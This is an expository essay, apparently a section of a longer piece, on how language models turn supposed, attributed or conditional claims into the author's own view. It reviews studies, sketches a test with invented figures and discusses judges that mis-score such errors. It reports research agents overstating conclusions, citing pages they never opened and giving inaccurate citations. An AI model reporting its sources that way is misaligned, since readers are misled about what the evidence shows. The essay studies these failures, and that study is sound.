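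A researcher could still use the data to help find undischarged suppositions, by looking for conclusions that trace back, arrow by arrow, to an assumption that nothing later attacks. Someone would have to read each match, because a conclusion that holds in every possible case also traces back to assumptions but no longer depends on any one of them.

An undischarged supposition may not harm the final answer. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of the erroneous steps in the reasoning models' traces had no connection to the final answer, mostly because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% contributed to a final answer that was still correct. These findings are more reassuring for a mathematics problem with a numerical answer than for an essay, where readers take in the intermediate claims as well as the conclusion.

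A trace also may not show how the model arrived at its next step. Lee and colleagues compared their arrows with an existing measure of influence: how much the probabilities of a later step's words change when an earlier step is hidden from the model. On QwQ's mathematics traces, this measure predicted the arrows better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that always picked the nearest earlier steps. When a trace refers back to an assumption made 40 steps earlier, the model's computation may depend much more on the last few lines.

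### Why a proof checker catches a missing "if"

Software that checks formal proofs doesn't let a supposition slip through in this way, because it keeps a record of what each line depends on. For the conditional proof in the first section, the record looks like this:

| Line | Claim | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any rise that costs no jobs cuts poverty (premise) | 1 |
| 2 | This rise costs no jobs (supposition) | 2 |
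| 3 | This rise cuts poverty | 1, 2 |
| 4 | If this rise costs no jobs, it cuts poverty | 1 |

Line 3 follows from the lines above it, but it still depends on the supposition in line 2. Only the step to line 4 removes that dependence, by adding the "if". Someone who submits line 3 as a consequence of the premise alone gets an error, however natural the sentence sounds.

Lean, a widely used proof checker, tracks suppositions by giving each one a name, such as *h*. Any proof that relies on the supposition has to refer to *h*. The name exists only within the part of the proof where the supposition holds, so a reference to it from outside fails, just as a program fails when it refers to a variable that doesn't exist.

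English prose has no such column. The sentence "This rise cuts poverty" reads the same whether or not it depends on a supposition, so readers have to keep track of that themselves, and so does a model writing the next paragraph.

A checker also guarantees only the theorem as stated. An author can include the supposition in the theorem, as in "if a rise costs no jobs and Smith is right, the rise pays for itself", and the checker will rightly accept the proof. A model that then describes the result in English as "a proof that the rise pays for itself" drops the condition after the check. An author can also add the supposition as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean lists the axioms behind a theorem only when a user requests them.

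### From an assigned essay to a stated opinion

If a model adopted a supposition, this would show up in what it says after the exercise. The closest evidence comes from GPT-4o's essays about Vladimir Putin, mentioned earlier, which the model wrote to order. Lehr and colleagues borrowed a classic procedure from social psychology, in which experimenters gently persuade people to argue against their own views and then measure whether those views have changed. People tend to move towards what they have argued. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people can reduce by changing the belief.

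In two studies by Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote an essay of about 600 words for or against Putin and then rated him. The researchers either told it which side to take or said that it could choose, but that one kind of essay would help them more. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that when GPT-4o could choose, it rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after writing the positive essay than after the negative one, and his impact on Russia two points higher. Its ratings also moved towards the essay's position when it had no choice, but by much less. The researchers got the same result with essays about Xi Jinping and the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

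Each figure is the difference between GPT-4o's ratings after one kind of essay and its ratings after the other. If the two kinds moved GPT-4o equally far in opposite directions, each shifted the leadership rating by only 0.75 points. Lehr still called the effects enormous by the standards of research on people, whose opinion of a public figure seldom changes that much after a 600-word essay.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected that none of this requires anything like a self. A language model's answer depends on all the text it can currently read (its context window), including the user's messages and its own earlier replies. If that text includes an essay praising Putin, further praise becomes more likely, whether the model or someone else wrote the essay.

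They tested this by repeating the first study three times, adding runs in which the user's message supplied the essay instead of GPT-4o writing it. One repetition used the ordinary chat window, one sent the same prompts through the programming interface, and one put the whole exchange into a single block of text with labels for who had written what. GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the essay's position every time, including when it had written none of the text.

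This is strong evidence that a model doesn't have to write an essay to move towards its position, though the shift could still be larger when it does. Cummins and colleagues also didn't rerun the part of the experiment that produced the result Lehr and colleagues considered most remarkable, a larger shift after an apparent choice. They argue instead that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt often have large effects on a model's output, and that there is no evidence that offering a choice is different.

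In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues write that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and had said explicitly that their results don't indicate sentience. They also present new data that, they argue, invalidate the critics' evidence. Lehr had already told the Harvard Gazette that positive text in the context would naturally lead to more positive text, but he thinks this doesn't explain the effect of choice.

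### Adoption, or consistency with the text?

A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so unless the service stores notes between chats, GPT-4o starts the next conversation as if it had never written about Putin. "Adoption" can therefore only mean that the model treats the essay's position as its own for the rest of the conversation.

The shift after an assigned essay looks more like consistency with the text than adoption in this sense. If GPT-4o were committing itself to what it had written, an essay from the user should have had little effect, because nobody becomes committed to a view by receiving somebody else's essay. (An essay can persuade its reader, of course, but that would be a different process from the one that Lehr and colleagues proposed.)

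The effect of choice is harder to explain. If the model were simply pulled towards positive words, having a choice should make no difference. But offering a choice also changes the text, and a model that has just written that it will take the positive side may write a warmer essay than one following an order. Giving the model identical essays and varying only the words about choice would separate the effect of choice from the effect of a warmer essay.

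Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o drew on its memory of the psychology literature. Lehr told the Gazette that nothing in the literature suggests that language itself carries cognitive dissonance the way it carries biases about social groups. But the same article describes demonstrations of dissonance as standard material in introductory psychology courses, so GPT-4o's training data very probably included accounts of how people behave in them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests models on other classic experiments, such as Asch's on conformity, warns that new materials can rule out word-for-word recall but not a more abstract memory of what an experiment should show. Replacing Putin with Xi therefore doesn't rule out this explanation.

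Much of this dispute makes no practical difference to someone developing an argument with a model. On either account, several hundred words in favour of a position can shift the model's later answers in the same conversation towards it. Cummins and colleagues' account is more worrying, because it implies that a long statement of an opponent's case could have the same effect even if the user wrote all of it.

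Still, an essay praising Putin contains no "suppose" to mark its claims as provisional. Du and colleagues' experiment with false capitals did use that word, but it couldn't distinguish reasoning within a supposition from accepting it as fact. A clearer test would be to let the model finish reasoning from "a rise costs no jobs", tell it the supposition is over, and then ask whether rises cost jobs. Ratings of a politician are also easier to change than answers to factual questions, because no rating is plainly wrong.

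GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be less affected by irrelevant context. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave higher ratings of a suspect's guilt when the incriminating evidence came last rather than first, but the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. The order of evidence differs from the slant of an essay, but both affect ratings when they shouldn't.

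### Writing in the author's name

A model that extends somebody's draft writes in that person's voice, so it can assign them a view without naming them. An economist who opposes minimum wage rises might begin a draft by assuming, for the sake of argument, that a rise eliminates no jobs. If the model ends the draft with "We should therefore raise the minimum wage", it has used that assumption to make the economist recommend a policy they oppose.

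Models can change an author's position even when no supposition is involved. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked only to correct the grammar of essays about self-driving cars also changed the claims, and moved essays with a variety of views towards supporting the cars. In a separate experiment, where people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who had none. The researchers conclude that the essays failed to convey what their users thought, although people with weak opinions may also have been more willing to let a model write for them.

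Neither result shows a model adopting a supposition. The edited essays moved towards a common position whatever they had originally argued, and many of the essays about money took no side. If a model did the same to the economist's draft, it might end by endorsing the rise either because it had lost track of the supposition or because it tends to endorse such policies whatever the draft assumes.

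## Testing whether a model keeps the distinction

A test of whether a model separates assumed claims from endorsed ones would change a claim from assumed to endorsed, or the reverse, and leave the rest of the passage the same. No published benchmark seems to do this with whole arguments, or to include direct questions about whether the author endorses each claim. A few exams and labelled collections of texts come close for some kinds of claim.

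### Exam questions about a statement's role

The nearest existing questions come from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) collected 6,138 logical reasoning questions for *ReClor*, mostly from real LSAT papers and the GMAT, a business school equivalent. They sorted the 1,000 questions in their test set into 17 types. In one type, called "role", the test-taker has to identify the role a particular statement plays in an argument.

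In one example, an author argues against the view that punishment should be proportional to the offence but harsher for repeat offenders. The author says this view implies that things an offender did years ago affect how serious a new offence is. The question is what role that implication plays in the argument. The correct answer is that it is an allegedly untenable consequence of a view the author rejects. The three wrong answers are that it is a premise, the overall conclusion, or something the argument gives grounds to accept. All three treat the implication as a claim the author holds, so choosing any of them is an endorsement error.

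Only 32 questions in the test set (3.2%) are role questions, and some of those will concern statements that the author endorses.

Recent models make few mistakes on the LSAT. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models an LSAT from April 2025, after their training data ended. The six larger models answered between 92% and 100% of the 77 questions correctly, with Kimi K2 Thinking getting every question right. Ku reports scores by section rather than by question type, but the totals still limit how badly a model can have done on role questions. On a larger set of older LSATs, GPT-5 got 99.1% of 633 logical reasoning questions right, so it missed about six. If role questions are as common there as in *ReClor*, there were about 20 of them. GPT-5 would then have answered about 14 correctly even if all its mistakes were on role questions, and it probably did much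 better.

So strong models can usually recognize a rejected claim when an exam question points to it and lists possible descriptions. But the passages in *ReClor* average only about 74 words, so the marker is close to the claim, and a model writing a summary has no question pointing it to the claim.

The options in a multiple-choice question can also give away the answer. Yu and colleagues trained models on the options alone, without the passage or the question, and the models still picked many of the right answers. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) tested models on follow-up questions about the reasoning in these items. Removing the passage lowered scores by about 4 points when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did not lower them when it contained five. Any test of whether a model can tell whose claim something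 is should also be run without the passage, because correct answers don't show that a model can read the passage if it can give them without it.

### Labels in court judgments and research papers

Some legal datasets label a party's argument separately from the court's reasoning, the distinction that Westlaw's research tool missed. For *HKJudge*, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten trained annotators assign one of 26 roles to every sentence in 4,000 Hong Kong criminal judgments. They write that the boundary between the facts and the judge's inferences tends to depend on "whose voice is speaking", since a party's argument and a judge's reasoning can use similar words. *HKJudge* also has a label for an appeal court's account of the lower court's decision. *LegalSeg* (2025), which covers Indian judgments, has separate labels for the petitioner's arguments, the respondent's arguments and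 the court's reasoning.

Xuan and colleagues report that language models did worse than the expert annotators. That result combines all the roles, including some that are easy to confuse for other reasons, such as a lawyer's assertion and a lawyer's admission. Counting how often a model labels a party's argument in these data as the judge's reasoning would be more useful here. That count would be close to a direct test for attributed claims, but it would not cover suppositions, because none of the 26 labels is for a supposition.

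Verma, Lüking and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction*, labelled claims in research papers as either the authors' own or reported from earlier work. These labels are a weak test of whether a model can tell the two apart, because 95% of the 199 claims were the authors' own, and a program that always answered "own" would be right 95% of the time. The researchers had deliberately taken fewer sentences from introductions and sections on related work, where authors mostly discuss other people's claims. Annotators agreed well (0.80, where 1 is perfect) on whether a sentence contained a claim, but that figure doesn't cover whose claim it was. The method also treats sentences one at a time to avoid tracing connections across a long document, although a reader has to trace them when a claim depends on a "suppose" three paragraphs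 earlier.

### One claim in five framings

A purpose-built test could put the same claim into several versions of a passage. A claim about running and the heart works better than one about the minimum wage, because changing one word makes it believable or unbelievable. Economists disagree about the minimum wage, and a model may have no firm view on it.

| Framing | Wording | Does the author endorse the claim? |
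|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Regular running weakens the heart. | Yes |
| Supposition | Suppose regular running weakens the heart. | No |
| Attribution | My opponent Hale holds that regular running weakens the heart. | No |
| Antecedent | If regular running weakens the heart, insurers should charge runners more. | No |
| Denial | Regular running does not weaken the heart. | No, the author rejects it |

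Each passage has a matching version in which running "strengthens" the heart. Before the test, the researchers ask the model about each claim separately to find out which ones it rejects.

They also vary the distance between marker and claim. In the near version, both are in the same sentence. In the far version, the passage opens with "Suppose the following account of running is true" or "Hale's account of running goes as follows", and the claim appears three paragraphs later as a plain sentence. The asserting passage contains the same three paragraphs, so length alone can't explain a difference between framings. "If" and "not" must be in the same sentence as the claim, so those two framings have only a near version. There are 16 passages for each topic.

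The model does three tasks with every passage, each in a new conversation:

- Summarize the passage in two sentences. The model fails if the summary presents a supposed, attributed or denied claim as the author's view.
- Quote the sentence that states the author's view of what running does to the heart, or reply that there isn't one. The model fails if it quotes the claim from a passage that only supposes it.
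- Continue the passage, which ends with "I turn now to my own advice to runners." Relying on the claim is correct if the author asserted it and a failure if the author only supposed it.

The last sentence of the passage ends the supposition. Without it, a model could correctly continue reasoning from the supposition.

### Working out the effects

The main measure is the endorsement rate, the percentage of outputs that present the claim as the author's own view. All numbers below are invented.

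Imagine that a model's summaries report the claim as the author's view for 95% of asserting passages, whether or not the claim is believable. For suppositions, they do so for 20% of believable claims and 8% of unbelievable ones. Let A and S be the endorsement rates for assertions and suppositions, with b for believable and u for unbelievable. Then

framing effect = ½ [(A_b − S_b) + (A_u − S_u)] = ½ [(95 − 20) + (95 − 8)] = 81 points

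believability effect = S_b − S_u = 20 − 8 = 12 points

This model mostly follows the framing, but it makes an endorsement error in 14% of its summaries of suppositions. The asserting passages are needed for comparison because a model that wrote "The passage discusses running and health" every time would never make an endorsement error, but its framing effect would be zero.

Splitting the suppositions by distance could give this:

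| | Marker in the same sentence | Marker three paragraphs earlier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 11% | 29% | 20% |
| Unbelievable | 3% | 13% | 8% |
| Average | 7% | 21% | 14% |

Distance adds 14 points here, slightly more than believability does. Believability matters more when the marker is far away (16 points) than when it is close (8 points). A model with this pattern would seem to rely on a claim's believability when it fails to track the marker.

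The 12-point effect of believability may arise because the model is worse at telling suppositions from assertions when the claim is believable, or because it is more likely to attribute believable claims to authors whether a passage supposes or asserts them. By the signal detection measure used for belief bias, a general tendency of this size would also lower the endorsement rate for unbelievable assertions from 95% to about 86%. In the invented results the rate stays at 95%, which points to the first explanation.

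Summaries that leave the claim out should be counted separately, because a model could lower its error rate across all summaries just by leaving the claim out more often. Suppose that out of 100 summaries of suppositions, 14 endorse the claim, 46 correctly report it as a supposition and 40 don't mention it. The error rate is 14% of all the summaries but 23% of those that mention the claim.

The test also has to be fairly large. With 100 suppositions of each kind, the 95% interval around the 12-point difference would run from about 2.5 to 21.5 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points would take about 360 of each kind.

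### When the scorer makes the same mistake

Fifty topics would produce 2,400 outputs, and researchers usually use an LLM judge to score that many. The judge can make the same mistake as the model it scores. For example, it may record the faithful summary "The author supposes that running weakens the heart" as an endorsement because it contains the words "running weakens the heart".

Carson Rodrigues withdrew a published claim in 2026 after finding that a judge might have made this kind of mistake. Rodrigues had teams of three AI agents plan a trip, and gave the booking agent the wrong destination. In the original preprint, Rodrigues reported that the hallucination rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when every agent could read its teammates' outputs, and concluded that errors were spreading between agents. But the judge may have flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an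 agent was pointing out a teammate's mistake by remarking that the booking record listed Lisbon although the task said Barcelona.

The original runs hadn't saved the agents' full outputs, so nobody can score them again. In the second version, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues instead re-scored a later, unpublished version of the experiment. Three judges from different companies looked at 1,832 outputs and gave each of six facts about the trip one of four labels:

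- asserted wrong: the output states a wrong value, or plans on it, as its own
- attributed: a wrong value appears only as what another agent or source says, or as one side of an open conflict
- asserted correct: the output addresses the fact and gets it right
- absent: the output doesn't address the fact

A judge that flags every wrong value adds the first two labels together. Any change it finds is therefore the sum of two changes:

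change in mentions = change in assertions + change in attributions

+0.1996 = −0.0208 + 0.2204

Each figure is a change in the average share of the six facts. When agents could read each other's outputs, they mentioned wrong values about 20 percentage points more often, almost entirely because they were reporting what a teammate had said. They asserted wrong values slightly less often, but the difference was not distinguishable from zero. Of the 50 outputs from a planner or advisor that had seen the wrong destination, the judges found that 49 attributed it to someone else and none asserted it.

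In the invented results for the matched passages, 14 summaries in 100 endorsed the supposition and 46 correctly reported it as a supposition. A judge that counted every mention as an endorsement would count those 46 correct summaries against the model. It would record an endorsement rate of 60% instead of 14%, and the framing effect would shrink from 81 points to 35.

### How far to trust the re-score

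The three judges agreed fairly well about which wrong values an output asserted (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.763, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and less well about all four labels (0.654). When Rodrigues merged assertions and attributions into mentions, the judges' majority also agreed with the original judge at 0.708. However, the judges could all share a mistake. No human has checked their labels yet, though Rodrigues has set aside 120 outputs for a person to label.

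The result also depends somewhat on the judge and the prompt. In later runs, two Claude models scored the outputs using six versions of the prompt. Eleven of the twelve combinations showed no increase in asserted errors, although many replies in two of them broke off too early to use. The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a paraphrased prompt, showed a 2.5-point increase. With 40 new trials per condition, asserted errors fell by about 5 points if both judges had to agree on a label and rose by 1.6 points if one was enough. These results differ by a few points in either direction, far less than the original judge's 26.5-point increase, so the main correction looks sound for this experiment even if the exact effect on assertions isn't settled.

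The result was clearer when a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, played the agents. Sharing outputs reduced asserted errors from 15.6% to 1.8%, as scored by the same model, while mentions rose from 34.5% to 57.3%.

Before using the four labels on the arguments in the matched passages, one would need to add a label for claims that are only supposed or conditional. Under Rodrigues's prompt, the judge chooses "asserted wrong" if the output "states, assumes or plans on" a wrong value. That makes sense for a travel agent, since an agent that assumes the trip is to Lisbon will book a flight there. In an essay, the same rule would count every supposition as an assertion.

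The test also needs a check that it can detect the error in question. Rodrigues compared teams with and without planted errors. The asserted score should be higher for teams with planted errors, and it was, by 12 points. But 97% of that difference came from the booking agent, which was instructed to give the wrong details, so the comparison doesn't show that the judges would notice an agent adopting a teammate's error. For the matched passages, researchers could write two summaries of each supposition themselves, one faithful and one with an endorsement error, and see whether the judge can tell them apart.

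### Checklists for judges

Another approach is to ask the judge many narrow questions in place of one broad one. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write 30 questions for checking news summaries. Several come very close to the subject. One asks whether the summary presents a speculative or conditional statement as a definite fact. Another asks whether it attributes a claim or opinion to someone without support from the source, which should catch "The author argues that a rise would cut poverty". (The model wrote that question twice, word for word.)

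The judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. A program averages the scores within five groups of six questions. A small neural network, trained on English summaries that people had labelled, then uses the averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful. With a large Qwen model as the judge, this method averaged 74.9% balanced accuracy across eight other languages, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the same model directly gave 70.1%, and two other checklist methods, CheckEval and RocketEval, gave 71.5% and 72.0%.

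Those figures validate only the overall verdict. The human labels record whether a summary is faithful, not whether it presents a condition as a fact, so the judge could be bad at detecting that error and still do well overall by catching wrong names and numbers. Averaging can also hide the error. If 10 means no problem, a summary that scores 10 on five questions and 1 on the question about conditions still averages 8.5.

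Pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they include "the author supposes that" would test this better. A model's answers about conditions and attribution should change between the two summaries, while its answers about numbers and dates should stay the same.

Human coders also need a category for lost attributions. The person who coded the answers in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* used a list of hallucination types that had none, and put many of these cases under "miscellaneous". The study suggests adding "attribution loss" as a type.

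### Passages that people read differently

Before a model is tested, several people should read each passage and say whether the author accepts the claim, rejects it or does neither. Readers may not interpret the passage as its writer intended.

Trained readers can agree quite well on such distinctions. The annotators in *HKJudge* reached a kappa of 0.8 on the sentences that more than one of them labelled. Their hardest cases concerned commitment. One sentence reported that a lawyer, Mr Wu, "accepted" that the defendant had caused a witness to lose his property. Mr Wu might have been admitting this on the defendant's behalf or merely stating it, and the correct reading depended partly on whether he had the authority to bind his client.

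*Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that most disagreements between annotators were about whether a text supported a statement or left it open. The models' most common mistake was to treat an open statement as supported. A model that mistakes a supposition for the author's view makes the same kind of error, since the author has left the claim open. People may therefore disagree most about the passages that matter most to the test. An error rate of 14% would mean little if one reader in seven also thought that the author endorsed the claim.

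Some authors don't make clear whether they endorse a claim or only assume it. A writer may suppose in the first paragraph that running weakens the heart, and by the fifth give advice as though this had been proved. The writer may have come to believe the claim, or may have forgotten that it was only an assumption. A good summary would report that the writer supposed the claim and later relied on it. Passages like this shouldn't count towards the main error rate, but they are worth keeping as a separate set, because a model that confidently assigns the writer a view there is overstating what the text supports.

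### Texts the model already knows

A model summarizing Descartes hardly needs the word "suppose" to identify the evil spirit as a supposition, because its training data contain many accounts that describe it as one. New passages avoid this problem. Ku's study helps show how much memorization matters by comparing scores on the April 2025 exam, which no model could have seen, with scores on older exams that the models might have memorized. The six larger models' scores differed by less than three points, so memory probably didn't help them much.

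Researchers could also alter a famous text so that its author sincerely asserts a claim that was only an assumption in the original. A model relying on its memory of the original would still describe the claim as an assumption.

Newly written passages, however, tend to be short and artificial. Essays published after a model's training data ended would be more realistic, but people would have to label the claims by hand, and the essays wouldn't come with matched versions that differ by only one word.

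### Misreading or careless wording?

If a summary presents an assumption as the author's own claim, the model may have misunderstood the passage, or it may have understood but left out "suppose" to save space. To help tell which happened, a tester can give the model the same passage in a new conversation and ask, "Does the author claim that running weakens the heart, deny it, or neither?"

| Summary | Answer to the question | Likely explanation |
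|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The model misread the passage |
| Wrong | Right | It lost the marker while writing |
| Right | Wrong | It copied the marker without using it, or answered a different question, such as whether running weakens the heart |

The second row is less certain than it looks because the question draws attention to the claim's status. A model might read the passage properly when asked about it and carelessly when summarizing. Varying the length of the summary gives independent evidence. If the errors mostly disappear when the word limit rises from 30 to 80, lack of space probably caused them. If they remain at 80 words, and also when the instructions say to keep suppositions marked as suppositions, misreading is more likely.

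Examining a model's internal representations could also help. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies a different task, recognizing AI-written text, but it separates what a model represents internally from what it answers. Each of its four models identified at most 16% of a set of AI-written messages as AI-written, whichever version of the prompt it received. In a study of this kind, researchers need to know what the model should represent. They can know this with matched passages, because the framing determines the right answer.

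Researchers could train a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell supposed claims from asserted ones. If the classifier succeeded on passages that the model then summarized wrongly, the activations would have contained the distinction, but the model would not have used it in the summary. But the classifier might only have learned to detect the word "suppose". To rule that out, the researchers could record the activations at the claim itself in the far versions, where the claim is the same plain sentence in both framings, and test the classifier on markers missing from its training, such as "imagine" and "let us grant".

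## What the errors mean for research done with a model

A literature review groups authors by their positions, so an endorsement error puts an author in the wrong group. For example, a review might cover 20 papers on the minimum wage, 10 concluding that a rise reduces employment and 10 that it doesn't. One paper in the first group opens with "Suppose a minimum wage rise doesn't reduce employment" and goes on to refute this. If a model takes the opening as the author's view, the review will report that 9 papers conclude that a rise reduces employment and 11 that it doesn't. It may also cite the refuted premise as evidence.

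Conditional forecasts are just as easy to misreport. An economist might write that poverty will fall by two points if a minimum-wage rise causes no job losses, but give that condition only a 20% chance. If nothing else would bring about such a fall, the economist thinks it at most 20% likely. The summary "The economist forecasts a two-point fall in poverty" omits the condition and presents an outcome the economist considers unlikely as a prediction.

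Human authors have made the literature similarly misleading. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people behave differently because they are being studied. Of these, 468 affirmed the effect, 105 were neutral and only 40 were negative. Some authors may have read the critique and disagreed with it, so the 468 articles aren't necessarily all misreadings. But a model that searches this literature will mostly find the critiques cited in articles that affirm the effect.

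### Real sources, wrong claims

A reader can catch an invented reference by looking it up. That check misses an endorsement error, because the paper exists and contains the words attributed to it. To catch this error, the reader has to read enough of the paper to see who endorses the claim.

Wrong numbers can be hard to spot for the same reason. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) checked numbers in papers written by AI research agents against the agents' own files. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values from the wrong place, such as a different experiment or run, and the other 6 were missing from the files.

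In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM the full text of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The tools had to supply a quotation from each article and classify its discussion of the plume as substantial or passing. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched its article word for word, as did 94 of NotebookLM's 101. All three tools correctly classified the 18 substantial articles, but they also classified 40% to 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. A review that relied on these labels would therefore exaggerate how much research there is on the plume, even if every quotation were accurate.

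When the same tools wrote a synthesis of the articles, NotebookLM credited two authors with a sentence that a referee had written about their manuscript. A reader can catch that mistake by searching the article for the sentence, but could not use the same search to catch a model reporting something an author only supposed as the author's own view.

### The arithmetic of repeated handling

A claim may go through several rewrites before a researcher sees it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes research systems in which one agent summarizes web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third writes the report.

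Suppose each rewrite turns 5% of the remaining suppositions into assertions, independently of the other rewrites. (The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the real rate.) A supposition then has a 0.95 chance of surviving one rewrite and a 0.95³ chance of surviving three. The share lost is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143

or about 14%, which is nearly 6 claims in 40. This assumes that no rewrite restores a lost "suppose", which is reasonable if each agent sees only the previous agent's text.

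Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Some suppositions are harder to track than others, perhaps because the marker is far away. If each rewrite loses half of what remains of the hardest tenth of suppositions and none of the rest, the first rewrite still loses 5% of the total, but three lose only 8.75%.

The total can also be higher than 14%. An early rewrite might keep "suppose" but move it further from the claims it covers, which makes the next rewrite more likely to drop it. With loss rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, three rewrites lose about 32%. If a single "suppose" covers all 40 claims, the average loss is still about 6, but roughly one report in seven loses all 40 and the rest lose none.

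Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage builds up in other kinds of editing. They had 19 models edit a document, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into categories, and then reverse the edit. They scored how much of the original came back, with 100 for a perfect match, and ran ten of these round trips in a row. The table compares some of their scores with those expected if every round trip did the same proportional damage as the first.

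| Model | After 1 | After 3, predicted | After 3, actual | After 10, predicted | After 10, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 72.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 55.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 83.9 | 85.4 | 55.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 41.1 | 48.3 |

After ten round trips, all 19 models had done better than a constant error rate would predict, though after three, GPT-5 and one other model had done worse. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, so perhaps a few documents are badly damaged early and the rest stay intact. The documents were ledgers, recipes and the like, so we can't tell from the scores how often a model drops a "suppose" from an argument.

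Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Belem and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing made medical text sound more certain, and *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes how repeated translation gradually distorts a text.

### Audits of research assistants

Most audits check whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across deep-research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. On debate questions, the share of answers that gave only one side ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5's deep-research mode to 94.8% for Copilot's.

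*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of cited claims passed a fact check against the page. More searching lowered the pass rate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The method may be too harsh, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may belong to only some of them.

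*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the audit that comes closest to measuring endorsement errors. It measures how often conclusions are stronger or broader than the evidence in the cited documents, for instance because they omit the conditions under which a result holds. An LLM judge found material overstatement in 23% to 32% of conclusions from two GPT-5.6 models, 45% to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because in a check of 73 claims a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags.

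The agents seldom opened the pages they cited. Luna, one of the GPT-5.6 models, opened 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. An extract of that length can hold the whole minimum wage passage, but it would miss a "suppose" three paragraphs earlier in an essay. Shorter answers also lose caution. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that adding web search cut hedging by up to 60% but left confident language in place.

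Models do better with one document at a time. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) reports that source articles fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in AI summaries and contradicted only 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article couldn't confirm. Hirsch and colleagues found the same contrast within one system, Nvidia's AI-Q. Extracts copied from single documents had problems 3.8% of the time, against 70.8% of sentences in notes that combined several. (Their count includes missing citations as well as false statements.)

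### How often people check

People rarely open the sources that AI answers cite. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in the overview. Most of those people were probably not doing research. But in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, and the students still clicked on references no more than about 12% of the time and were mostly satisfied with the answers.

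Researchers have more reason to check. In logs from a scientific research assistant, *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found that users engaged more with supporting citations as they gained experience. But in a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. Some reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) had found no guidance on how to check references.

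Checking doesn't always catch the error, either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in research reports from their own fields, and hid test claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right. Four in five test claims contained a planted error, so they must have misjudged at least about 24% of the planted errors, even if they got every sound claim wrong. Some planted errors involved dropped qualifiers, but the overall score doesn't show how often the specialists caught those.

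### A working procedure

A researcher can guard against endorsement errors in four steps. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

Start by having the model list each important claim with its status, its holder and the passage that fixes the status. For the essay version of the minimum wage argument, the list might begin like this:

| Claim | Status | Holder | Passage that fixes the status |
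|---|---|---|---|
| A rise costs no jobs | Supposed, then rejected | Nobody | "Suppose…" (paragraph 1); "But the first step fails" (paragraph 5) |
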